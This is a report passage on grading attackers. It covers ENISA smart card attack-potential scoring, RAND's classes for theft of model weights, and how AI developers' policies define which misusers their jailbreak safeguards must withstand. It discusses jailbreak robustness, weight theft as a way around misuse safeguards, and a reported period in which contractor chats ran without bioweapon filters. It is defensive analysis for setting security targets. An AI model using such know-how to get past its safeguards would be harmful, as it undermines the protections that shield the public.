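*Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, explains that organisations relying on certificates need to know how much effort an attack takes the first time and how much it takes once someone has published a script for it online. ENISA assumes that a different attacker carries out the exploitation with full instructions. It calls this the worst case because rival criminal groups may not share their methods. ENISA's web page for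 the guidance, *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024), lists a final text dated 16 December 2025 as the applicable version.

The smart card table has its own points, shown here as identification/exploitation:

| Factor | Categories and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under an hour 0/0; under a day 1/3; under a week 2/4; under a month 3/6; over a month 5/8; over four months 6/10 |
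| Expertise | Layman 0/0; proficient 2/2; expert 5/4; multiple experts 7/6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0/0; restricted 2/2; sensitive 4/3; critical 6/5; known to only a few individuals 9/not practical |
| Access to the product | Under 10 samples 0/0; under 30 samples 1/2; under 100 samples 2/4; over 100 samples 3/6 |
| Equipment | None 0/0; standard 1/2; specialised 3/4; bespoke 5/6; multiple bespoke 7/8 |
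| Open samples | Public or not needed 0; restricted 2; sensitive 5; critical 9 (identification only) |

The number of samples replaces the window of opportunity, because attackers can buy cards and study them for as long as they like but may destroy many while doing so. ENISA limits how many samples an attack can use. For identification, the limit is the smaller of 2,000 and n/(1 + (log n)²), where n is the number of cards the manufacturer expects to build. For a run of 20,000 cards, the limit is 1,025, and an attack that needs more is rated "not practical".

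Open samples are cards on which a laboratory can run its own test software or switch off some protections. They save time, but a real attacker would have to steal them or find an accomplice. A laboratory that uses them therefore scores the attack twice, once as it carried out the attack, with points for the open samples, and once as an outsider would have to do it without them. The lower total normally counts.

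The evaluator adds the points from the two phases. A total of 15 or less earns no rating. A card resists Basic attackers at 16–20 points, Enhanced-Basic at 21–24, Moderate at 25–30 and High from 31. The labels in these bands refer to the attacker the card withstands, whereas those in the general table refer to the attacker who can break it.

In a hypothetical case, an expert needs three weeks, specialised equipment and some restricted documents to extract a key from a payment card. With the expert's instructions, a proficient person with similar equipment can repeat this on another card in less than a day.

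| Factor | General table | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Expertise | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Knowledge of the product | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Access | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| **Total** | **17** | **13** | **9** |

The general score of 17 is in the Moderate band, so the card meets AVA_VAN.3 and fails AVA_VAN.4. The smart card score is 22, with 13 points for identification and 9 for exploitation. This means the card resists Enhanced-Basic attackers, so the verdict is the same. But later attackers face only the 9 exploitation points. A card with 9 points for identification and 13 for exploitation would get the same rating, although the attack on it would be much harder to repeat on a large scale. If the laboratory instead extracts a master key that all the cards share, exploitation scores nothing, because the instructions already contain the key.

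### From attacker to requirement

A score measures how hard an attack is, but the developer still has to decide how hard it should be. ENISA's *SCSA Methodology* (2021) sets out a way to decide this for whole sectors, such as mobile networks, and is the clearest existing method for deriving a requirement from the type of attacker.

The sector's companies, customers and public authorities first describe scenarios in which an attack would damage their objectives, and rate each one from 1 to 5 for impact and for probability. A matrix combines the two ratings into a risk class, also from 1 to 5. A catastrophic impact always gives class 5, however improbable it is, because estimates of very low probabilities are prone to error. A negligible impact also gives class 5 if it is almost certain to occur, because small incidents add up.

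Analysts then consider which of ENISA's eleven types of attacker might attack. These include script kiddies (unskilled people using other people's tools), hacktivists, organised criminals and state-sponsored attackers. Analysts use records of past attacks to rate each relevant type as low, medium or high on 17 characteristics, such as equipment, funds and the ability to recruit insiders. If a type has reached the high level in one campaign out of four, it counts as high. ENISA doesn't rate individual groups within a type because they exchange tools and hire expertise from one another.

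The result is an attack potential from AP1 to AP5, which ENISA matches to the Common Criteria bands:

| Level | Adversary | Common Criteria band | Evaluation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP1 | Unskilled | Basic | AVA_VAN.1 or .2 |
| AP2 | Skilled, with limited resources and opportunity | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.3 |
| AP3 | Skilled, with significant resources and opportunity | Moderate | AVA_VAN.4 |
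| AP4 | Highly skilled, with significant resources and opportunity | High | AVA_VAN.5 |
| AP5 | Highly sophisticated, with significant resources and opportunity | Beyond High | None available |

Two requirements follow. The common security level sets how strong the protection must be, and the assurance level sets how thoroughly an evaluator must check it. Both run from 1 to 5, and the assurance levels correspond to AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. ENISA's default tables amount to two short rules:

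security level = max(risk class, attack potential)

assurance level = max(risk class, attack potential + 1)

The extra 1 is there because the two lowest evaluation levels both address Basic attackers. The assurance rule stops at AP4.

Suppose fraud against a ticketing system is unlikely and would have a moderate impact, which puts it in risk class 3. If the only plausible attackers are unskilled (AP1), the system needs security level 3 and assurance level 3. If they are criminals at AP4, it needs security level 4 and assurance level 5. The harm therefore sets a minimum, which a stronger attacker can raise. This approach largely settles the dispute among IEC 62443 users over whether to grade by attackers or by consequences. The sector's representatives may depart from these default levels if they document their reasons.

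ENISA illustrates the security levels with a login mechanism on a phone. The mechanism runs on an ordinary operating system at level 1, in a protected part of that system at level 3, and on a platform with defences against both physical and software attacks at level 5.

The method has no evaluation level for AP5, where ENISA places nation-state actors and sophisticated criminal groups. A system can combine several controls that each meet AVA_VAN.5, but ENISA warns that this may only slow the attacker enough for defenders to detect the attack and respond. The match between AP levels and bands is also a judgement, and ENISA labels the definitions as examples. It offers a second way to estimate attack potential, which follows the Common Criteria factors more closely, and recommends using that second way for products headed for certification until experience shows that the two agree.

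Standards and law have since adopted parts of this approach. iTeh Standards' *Guidelines on a sectoral cybersecurity assessment* describes a guideline that uses the same concepts of attack potential, meta-risk classes and common security levels. According to the Official Journal of the European Union (2025), secure elements, the tamper-resistant chips that store identity or payment credentials, are designed to meet at least AVA_VAN.4, a graded level of resistance to attackers. A draft standard, iTeh Standards' *Cybersecurity requirements for platforms of smartcards and similar devices including secure elements* (2026), sets AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5 for smart card platforms.

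### Adding up judgements

Braband criticised the failed IEC 62443 formula for multiplying scores that only indicate rank order. Common Criteria adds its scores, but the objection still applies because addition assumes that every point represents the same amount of difficulty. In the general table, 3 points separate a layman from a proficient person, public from restricted information, and one month from two. Nobody has shown that these steps are equally hard for an attacker. Common Criteria acknowledges that the values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for particular technologies.

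The verdict can depend on these values. An attack that takes an expert a month, with public information, unlimited access and standard equipment, scores 6 for expertise and 4 for time. The total is 10, so the product passes AVA_VAN.2. If the table gave experts 5 points, as the smart card table does for identification, the total would be 9 and the product would fail. The steps between categories can also be larger than the bands. Using up 100 copies of a product instead of 99 raises the opportunity score from 4 to 10. This could raise the total from 8 to 14 and take the product from failing every level to passing AVA_VAN.3. Evaluators may choose intermediate values near a boundary, which avoids the jump but relies even more on their judgement.

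The arithmetic is easier to defend here than in the IEC draft. If one attack needs at least as much of every factor as another, it will score at least as high under any table whose points rise with difficulty. The exact values matter when one attack needs more skill and the other more time. Adding points still has some justification in those cases, because attackers do trade one resource for another, although not at a fixed rate. Evaluators use the total only to place an attack above or below a threshold, not to measure risk. For smart cards, certification bodies can also give laboratories rated examples to compare the attack with.

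This defence is weaker for a new technology with no rated examples. According to ENISA, any IT product can be evaluated under Common Criteria schemes up to AVA_VAN.3, but higher levels are restricted to product categories with their own evaluation methods. The EU scheme has two such categories, smart cards and hardware devices with security boxes. ENISA warns against using these methods for other products without careful consideration, and says new guidance takes considerable time to develop.

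O'Donoghue (2026), in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, reports that evaluators nonetheless apply the smart card method to products it was not designed for, because few other accepted methods exist. O'Donoghue chairs a group of attack experts at GlobalPlatform, an industry association for secure devices. The smart card method concentrates on physical attacks, but remote attacks matter more for connected devices. Smart cards also often share secret keys, so losing one key endangers a whole class of cards. A phone chip usually has its own key, so losing it compromises only that phone unless the attacker can easily repeat the attack on others.

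O'Donoghue also objects that the method barely considers attacks that combine several flaws. Nearly every known remote attack on the protected area of a phone's processor uses more than one. His example uses four, each worth 6 to 8 points for identification. ENISA scores the whole attack path once rather than adding the four scores, which would total at least 24. If one expert finds all four flaws with the same equipment, only the time increases. Four one-week searches would score one point more than a single one-week search, and four one-month searches would score two points more than a single one-month search. These increases seem small for an attack that fails if any part is missing.

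GlobalPlatform's experts are working on ratings for software attacks. The ratings would distinguish low, medium and advanced attackers by their expertise on the product and the time they spend. O'Donoghue lists AI agents as a new topic in estimating that time.

### When evaluators disagree

Two competent evaluators can score the same attack differently, as the four-digit code shows. In the smart card scheme, the laboratory gives its reasons for each value in its report, and the developer can challenge them before certification. If the laboratory has extrapolated from partial results and the developer disputes this, the laboratory must do more tests. If they still can't agree, the certification body decides.

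ENISA also requires a laboratory to rate how difficult an attack would be for outsiders, since a laboratory that has refined its tools over years may find the attack easy. The laboratory must score the time an attacker would need, which may differ from the time it spent itself. Testing a new chip at AVA_VAN.5 takes about three person-months, and an evaluator is unlikely to attack a product for longer than three months. To award points for an attack of more than four months, the laboratory must support the extrapolation with measurements rather than intuition or a lucky success.

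These rules make scores more consistent and establish whose score counts, but they don't show that the agreed score is correct. Testing that would require comparing scores with the effort real attackers later needed.

### When attacks improve

A certificate reflects the attacks and tools available when it was issued. The smart card guidance classes equipment costing up to €10,000 as standard, between €10,000 and €200,000 as specialised, and above that as bespoke. If the equipment in the payment card example fell in price from €12,000 to €9,000, it would become standard. The identification and exploitation scores would each fall by 2 points, reducing the total from 22 to 18. The same card would then resist only Basic attackers and no longer meet AVA_VAN.3.

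ENISA expects the tables to need revision as computing power grows and tools become cheaper and easier to obtain. New techniques also lose points as they mature. At first the score includes the time and expertise spent inventing the technique, but evaluators stop counting these from a date set by the certification body. The earlier guidance, Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020), relies on certification bodies to coordinate such decisions across countries, since otherwise the same card could pass in one country and fail in another.

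ENISA recommends updating the sectoral method's attacker profiles regularly and defining in advance which events should trigger a new assessment, such as a new attack method or a change in attackers' motivation.

Reassessment corrects the rating but doesn't fix products already in use. Connected devices often receive patches, but smart cards are hard or impossible to update, as O'Donoghue points out. ENISA puts the normal life of a card generation at three to five years, so designers need to exceed the required score by enough that the card still meets it after attacks have improved for several years.

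## Attacker classes already used by AI developers and policymakers

AI developers already grade protection against theft of a model's weights by class of attacker. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they encode its abilities. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's classifiers, account checks or monitoring, so theft is one way around a misuse safeguard. But stealing weights takes different skills from tricking a model in conversation, and developers and regulators describe the attacker much more precisely for theft than for misuse.

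### RAND's five classes of attacker

Most of these developers and policymakers use the scale in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024). The report sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity, meaning the resources and abilities behind an operation. RAND interviewed 32 experts for it, including government security specialists and senior staff of AI companies.

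| Class | People | Time | Budget | Starting advantages | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person, broadly capable in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One such person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or access as an insider | Crime syndicates, disgruntled employees |
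| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure built over decades | The few top priorities of the most capable states |

Each class describes an operation rather than the organisation running it, so an intelligence agency has no fixed place on the scale. The most capable states can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, but they reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets. Developers therefore have to ask how much such an agency would want their particular model.

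Engineers should find it easier to agree on a ransomware gang's class than on its IEC level, because the classes come with numbers. RAND treats the class names as examples and gives the definitions precedence. It still ranks all attributes together on a single scale, where each class has all the capacities of the classes below it. RAND acknowledges that this is a simplification, since attackers' funding, expertise, staff and access vary separately.

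The simplification is most visible in OC3, which includes a criminal syndicate and a lone employee with a grudge. RAND groups them because defending against either costs about the same, although the defenses overlap only partly. A developer who aims to stop OC3 attackers therefore needs both sets of defenses.

### From an attack to a security measure

RAND SL1 to SL5 are the levels of security that a system needs to withstand OC1 to OC5 respectively. RAND describes its approach as closer to prescriptive standards such as IEC 62443 than to frameworks that let each organisation define its own requirements. It takes this approach because flexible frameworks let organisations reach very different ideas of what is secure, which matters when a failure would harm the public as well as the company.

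To decide which measures belong at which level, RAND first listed 38 attack vectors in nine categories, ranging from exploiting unpatched software to bribery, planting a job candidate and armed break-in. Most have precedents in real attacks. RAND included a few others because most of the experts who commented thought them likely to emerge, or because several experts reported cases that were not public.

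The experts then rated how feasible each vector is for each class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Each rating reflects roughly how likely a single operation would be to succeed against an average technology company with only widely available security. It takes into account whether the weakness exists, whether the attacker could exploit it, and whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk. An attack counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if more steps are needed.

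As a starting point, RAND put each security measure at the lowest level whose attacker is rated above 1 for the attack it counters. For example, if an attack is rated 1 for OC1 to OC3, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5, measures against it would begin at RAND SL4. Eight of the 38 attack vectors follow this general pattern, so a company that wants protection only from criminals and hobbyists can leave them out, but a company worried about states cannot.

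RAND then revised the lists with the experts, partly to add redundancy. RAND SL3 calls for two independent layers of security, RAND SL4 for four and RAND SL5 for eight, because RAND assumes that stronger attackers will have secret ways through some of the layers.

Like refusal rates, the ratings describe only one attempt. RAND points out that if many groups of the same class attack the same company, the chance that at least one succeeds is higher than the rating indicates.

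### Weaker evidence about states

The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. They largely agreed on the measures for RAND SL1 and SL2 but differed over details of RAND SL3. Some thought the RAND SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. These views differ too much for their average to be very useful.

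One reason is that there is little public evidence. Several national security experts told RAND that most attacks by highly resourced states never become public, so an estimate based on detected operations would be too low. Opinions also varied more about physical access, supply chains and human spies than about ordinary hacking. Most of the experts agreed that nobody could be confident about the feasibility of attacks specific to AI.

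RAND also warns against grading states by what an attack costs. An estimate might put the cost of buying or developing a method of breaking into a web browser at $500,000. A state that keeps a stock of such methods has already paid for them and uses the same one against several targets, so attacking another target costs it much less. The smart card scheme makes a similar distinction between identification and exploitation. A total that includes development is reasonably accurate for a first-time attacker but overstates the difficulty for a state.

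RAND hedges its definitions of the levels. RAND SL1 to SL4 each describe a system that can "likely" thwart its attackers or most of them, whereas RAND SL5 describes one that "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024 RAND judged that RAND SL5 was not yet achievable and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

Two 2026 works built on this scale. The SL5 Standard covers the top level, and RAND drew up levels for protecting algorithmic insights, the research ideas behind better or cheaper models. RAND had already noted that model architecture is a small piece of information that many employees must know and that an engineer can carry out in memory. Insights probably need their own scale for the same reason. A hardware limit on how fast data can leave a building slows the theft of weights, which can take up terabytes, but it would not protect an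 idea.

RAND's operational capacity scale measures the ability to break into organisations. It does not cover misuse through a model's ordinary interface, which limits how much of it a developer can reuse. A trained microbiologist with no interest in computers might manage only an OC1 operation and still be among the more dangerous users of a model.

### The attackers in Anthropic's policy

For misuse, the most detailed text about attackers is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, lists capability thresholds and, for each one, gives Anthropic's own plan and a more ambitious recommendation for the whole industry. One threshold concerns sabotage by AI systems. The other three concern people, and the recommendations for those three address progressively stronger attackers.

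The lowest of the three thresholds covers known chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. This report counts such people as novices. The model's developer should argue convincingly that neither access to the product nor theft of the weights would much raise the chance of an individual user or a fairly small team causing a catastrophe.

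Anthropic expects this argument to rest on restricting the model or catching misuse quickly, with a strong case that jailbreaks can't "reliably, sustainably" get around these measures. Under this standard, a jailbreak that keeps working for weeks would refute the argument, but one that works once and stops working the next day would not.

The policy's next threshold covers novel weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. The attacker is a well-resourced team, for example a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of top universities. A model crosses the threshold if it lets such a team do what would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so later models don't raise it.

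At this threshold, the developer should argue that even well-resourced and well-staffed attackers are unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably. Anthropic thinks protecting the weights would probably take roughly RAND SL4 security, depending on who the strongest plausible attackers are. The team in this threshold doesn't fit the three classes well, because it is larger and richer than a skilled individual but needn't have a government behind it.

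Users backed by top-tier states appear explicitly only at the threshold for automated research, which applies to models that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of leading research teams in fields such as weapons development, energy and AI. For now, Anthropic tests models only on AI research. It would consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research doubled the pace of progress and further acceleration looked likely.

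The developer should then argue that no user or team, including those backed by a top-tier state, will become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. The argument must also cover malicious insiders, including the chief executive. Anthropic adds an exception for security, where companies or governments under a credible industry-wide safety regime would not need to treat each other as threats to their model weights. Which attackers count therefore depends on politics as well as capability.

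A model might greatly help a state's existing biological weapons programme without being able to automate research at an AI company. The model could still fall under the threshold for novel weapons, where the recommended argument covers threat actors in general. But for help with a known weapon, the recommendation would refer only to individual users and relatively small teams. According to Anthropic's (2026) version history, the policy gained a threshold in March 2025 for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" develop weapons, but version 3.4 has no weapons threshold defined in those terms.

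### What Anthropic plans and what it recommends

All of these arguments are part of the recommendations for the industry. Anthropic's plan for itself is more modest, and the gap between the plan and the recommendations is wider for more capable attackers.

At the threshold for known weapons, Anthropic will maintain or improve its current AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. These include classifiers at least as robust as its first generation, exemptions for trusted users, and several ways of looking for new jailbreaks, such as red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, and a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who report a working attack. Anthropic expects to keep meeting the industry recommendation at this threshold but does not guarantee it.

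At the threshold for novel weapons, Anthropic plans to apply protections "at least as strong" as ASL-3 to a wider set of uses, and to advise policymakers on detecting the most worrying routes. The recommendation asks for a higher standard because the attackers are stronger. Anthropic may well build stronger safeguards, but the minimum strength it commits to is the same as for novices, and it doesn't repeat its expectation of meeting the recommendation.

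Anthropic attributes this split to a collective action problem. If one careful company paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Anthropic has therefore made some commitments conditional. If it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development or release as needed until it can make a strong argument for safety. If all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will match or exceed their overall risk reduction.

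In its safety roadmap, Anthropic (2026) also says it can maintain the rigour of its protections but cannot assure "a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers", because attackers adapt. A permanent attacker grade would give that kind of assurance, so a dated grade, like a Common Criteria certificate, would be easier to defend.

Even an accurate grade applies only to the routes where the safeguard is running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic first released models with blocking classifiers for biological weapons in May 2025, but that contractors' chats went without them until April 2026. A test of the public product would have missed this gap. In a passage the article quotes, Anthropic conceded in its August 2026 Risk Report that the vendors' screening of those contractors could not stop even the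 attackers in the report's less demanding weapons scenario.

### Why Anthropic moved away from fixed levels

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy was closer to IEC 62443. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safety and security measures kept the risk below acceptable levels. These measures came in numbered sets called AI Safety Level standards, and more capable models needed higher sets.

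Anthropic had been loosening its levels for some time. In October 2024 it replaced detailed lists of ASL-3 safeguards with descriptions of the outcome they should achieve. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define the tests for each new level in advance, because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". If a model becomes dangerous in biology well before it becomes dangerous in AI research, a single level for the whole model will be too low for biology or too high for AI research. IEC 62443 deals with a similar problem by giving each zone a vector of seven values.

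In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers that its ASL-3 security standard covered. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but the change excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the weapons scenario in question involved many people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft by one of a small number of employees. This reasoning is plausible, but "protected to ASL-3" meant something different in June 2025 than it did in April.

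Anthropic (2026) presented Version 3, which completed the change, as a response to more than two years of experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings. Anthropic now keeps the ASL labels for protections that already exist. For future capabilities, it found a list of controls "overly rigid" and prefers to state what kind of argument a developer should make and which actors the argument should address. It says it can't yet give highly specific details in advance about which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold or which safeguards will be enough.

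So Anthropic dropped the fixed lists but kept the attacker classes. This counts against copying the part of IEC 62443 that assigns required functions to each level. It counts much less against the Common Criteria approach, where the developer may use any design and the evaluator assesses how much effort it takes to defeat it. A scale for misuse safeguards could specify the attacker and the allowed failure, and let developers choose how to meet that standard.

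The weakness of relying on arguments is that somebody has to judge them. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may differ widely on what makes a good risk assessment, and thinks the best solution would be for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. For now, its chief executive and a designated officer approve its Risk Reports, which are its regular assessments of its models. The policy requires outside review only when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and omits information that readers would need to assess the risk. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, may also request an outside review. thezvi (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not done so for the August report.

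GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, finds in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the new reports and roadmaps are valuable for transparency but still rely largely on self-reporting. It worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, though, it prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't follow. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone who writes as one of the people behind the policy, adds that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. On this account, the old levels were less binding than they looked. Outsiders can check a company against a fixed scale only if the company can't redefine the levels when they become inconvenient.

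### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI still uses named levels, but they grade the model's capability. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High capability as the ability to amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability as the ability to open unprecedented new ones. Under version 2 of the framework, from April 2025, a model reaches High for biological and chemical weapons if it can meaningfully help novices (people with a basic relevant technical background) create known threats. It reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or if it can complete the whole process without human intervention.

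OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* includes safeguards against malicious users but doesn't sort these users by skill, time or money. Under the framework, OpenAI doesn't deploy a High model until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A Critical model also needs such safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. An internal group of OpenAI's leaders recommends the level and type of safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, finds the proposed misuse safeguards sensible in direction but "very unclear" about what level of assurance would suffice.

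The Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, May 2026) explains how OpenAI's practices fit California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of the company's approach.

Testers may be unable to show that a model falls below a given capability level. OpenAI assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High in cybersecurity, but for a later model it concluded from test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical. A developer can infer from such a finding that it needs better safeguards, but not which attackers those safeguards should stop.

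The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, describes the people a model might help in terms of their resources. Its capability level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons applies to a model that gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to raise the expected harm at a severe scale. Before release, the company prepares a safety case, a structured argument that its safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The framework does not specify which class of attacker those safeguards must withstand.

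For theft, Google DeepMind recommends security broadly in line with RAND SL2 at this weapons level, while Anthropic associates novel weapons with RAND SL4. Readers can compare the two levels because both come from RAND's scale of attackers, but the thresholds cover different models, so the lower level doesn't by itself show that Google DeepMind is laxer. Readers can't compare the two companies' misuse safeguards this way.

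### American guidance and the EU code

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers misuse in AI 800-1, whose second public draft appeared in January 2025. The draft advises developers to draw up threat profiles, which describe who might misuse a model and what harm they might attempt, and to test their safeguards with these threats in mind. This is close to asking for a design target. But NIST does not define a common set of attackers, and each organisation decides how much misuse risk to accept, so two developers could follow the guidance and protect against quite different people.

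The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. To protect against model theft, developers who sign must define a security goal that names the attackers their measures should protect against, including outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders and any other attackers they expect. In setting this goal, they must consider what their models can do now and what they expect them to do later.

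The code is less specific about misuse. It treats significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors who want such weapons as a systemic risk. It also requires safeguards that are sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking, but doesn't specify which attackers they must withstand. The testing rules are a little more specific, in that evaluators should match the realistic ability of misusers to get dangerous help from a model. A developer still has to decide which misusers to consider and how long the safeguard must hold against them.

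The table separates the people a model might help from the people a safeguard must stop, because most of these texts specify only one group.

| Text | Whom the model might help | Whom the safeguard must stop | Safeguard required | Test of sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, theft | – | OC1 to OC5, one class per level | A list of measures for each level | Experts judge that the measures would probably thwart the class |
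| Anthropic's recommendation, known weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds | Individual users and relatively small teams | Restrictions or quick detection of misuse; precautions against opportunistic theft | Strong argument that jailbreaks don't work reliably and sustainably |
| Anthropic's recommendation, novel weapons | Well-resourced teams | Well-resourced and well-staffed attackers | Similar measures to a higher standard; roughly RAND SL4 | Strong argument that such attackers are unlikely to jailbreak reliably |
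| Anthropic's recommendation, automated research | Not limited to a class | Any user, including those backed by top-tier states; insiders | Similar measures to a higher standard, plus internal controls | Strong argument that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely |
| OpenAI, High | Novices | Malicious users, no class given | Safeguards before deployment | Risk "sufficiently minimized" |
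| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or anyone if the model works unaided | Malicious users, no class given | Safeguards during development too | Risk "sufficiently minimized" |
| Google DeepMind, weapons | Actors with low to medium resources | No class given for misuse; about RAND SL2 for theft | Safeguards with a safety case | Risk at an acceptable level |
| NIST draft | Actors in the developer's threat profiles | The same actors, as the developer describes them | Measures suited to the risk | The developer's own limit on misuse risk |
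| EU code, misuse | Malicious actors | No class given | Safeguards against adversarial pressure | "Sufficiently robust" |
| EU code, theft | – | Non-state outsiders, insiders and other expected attackers | Security measures | The developer's stated security goal |

### Whom the safeguard must stop

A model that helps novices may need a safeguard that also stops more capable attackers. The threshold identifies the least capable person who would gain a dangerous ability, and more capable people may gain from the same model. Novices could also get past a safeguard that none of them can break unaided, by using a universal jailbreak that somebody else has published.

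Anthropic's recommendations are the main exception among the misuse texts, since they specify whose use the argument must cover. They refer to "relatively small teams" but don't give a size, budget or working time for them, whereas RAND gives all three for attackers trying to steal model weights.

The document behind Anthropic's 2025 deployment safeguards contains some of the missing detail. Anthropic aimed to be robust to "persistent attempts to misuse" a model, so it required itself to identify the most likely paths to a weapon and put significant obstacles in them. It expected that attackers would need substantial guidance, with dozens of queries over weeks if not months, and would probably need a jailbreak to get it. It was most concerned about universal jailbreaks that were also highly effective. The expected timescale gives safeguard designers a duration to aim for. A design target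 would also need to specify the skill and resources of whoever finds the jailbreak, and what proportion of such attackers may succeed.

For state-backed attackers, the nearest thing to a test standard has been a comparison with bug bounty participants. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that found jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined, which it hoped would help it stay ahead of state-sponsored teams. By October it had an automated system that met the goal, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). The result shows that the company can now look for weaknesses faster than hundreds of outside testers, but not how long a state-sponsored team would need, because the bounty participants were not such a team.

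Anthropic observes that there is also no agreed framework for rating the severity of jailbreaks, although some unblock only minor misbehaviour and others a wide range of harmful help. It has proposed one for cybersecurity and asked governments and other developers to comment. Without a shared framework, two companies could both promise to stop the same well-resourced team and still disagree about whether a particular jailbreak counted as a failure.

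## Turning attacker grades into design targets for misuse safeguards

A developer could set design targets by scoring attacks as Common Criteria does and giving each safeguard its own level, as IEC 62443 does for groups of requirements. This combination is an illustration that no standards body has adopted, and its numbers are invented except those taken from the official Common Criteria tables.

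### Related work in standards bodies

The closest formal project is ISO/IEC 25959, which ISO lists as under development and which will apply attack potential to deep learning. ICCC's *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026), a summary of a talk at the International Common Criteria Conference in Rome, says that eight national standards bodies supported the project and that it was approved in 2025. The project's editors, from China, Korea, Japan and the US, are writing attack scenarios and metrics for the effort each one takes. BSI's *Application of attack potential to deep learning-based technology*, the British project page, gives the scope as image recognition in areas such as face recognition, autonomous driving and video surveillance, although others may use the standard's table elsewhere. An attacker in those areas usually wants the system to make a mistake, whereas someone misusing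 a language model wants a correct answer. The talk also covered language models and AI agents, but testing the metrics on a model product is only a possible future project.

The May 2026 draft of prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, supports the EU AI Act's cybersecurity requirements for high-risk AI systems. It covers poisoned training data, stolen models and crafted instructions that make a system act against its intended use, as many jailbreaks do. It sorts countermeasures by whether they prevent, detect, respond to, resolve or control an attack. It has clauses on acceptance criteria and on what testers should assume the attacker knows, but its contents list includes no attacker grades. The draft is concerned with unauthorised third parties, while most people who misuse a chatbot are customers with valid accounts.

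ICCC's *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (2026) proposes a Common Criteria protection profile for machine-learning systems in general. A protection profile is a reusable set of requirements for one type of product. Penetration tests under the proposed profile would focus on the AI-specific assets that prEN 18282 defines. Like the other two projects, it addresses the security of the AI system itself, not how hard it should be to get the system's help with a weapon.

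### What to evaluate and what counts as failure

For a misuse safeguard, the target of evaluation should be the deployed service, including its accounts, filters, monitoring and the staff who respond to alerts. Most of the protection lies outside the bare model, so testing the model alone would miss it. The evaluation should also cover access routes other than the public website, because the filters may be off on some of them, as they were for Anthropic's contractors.

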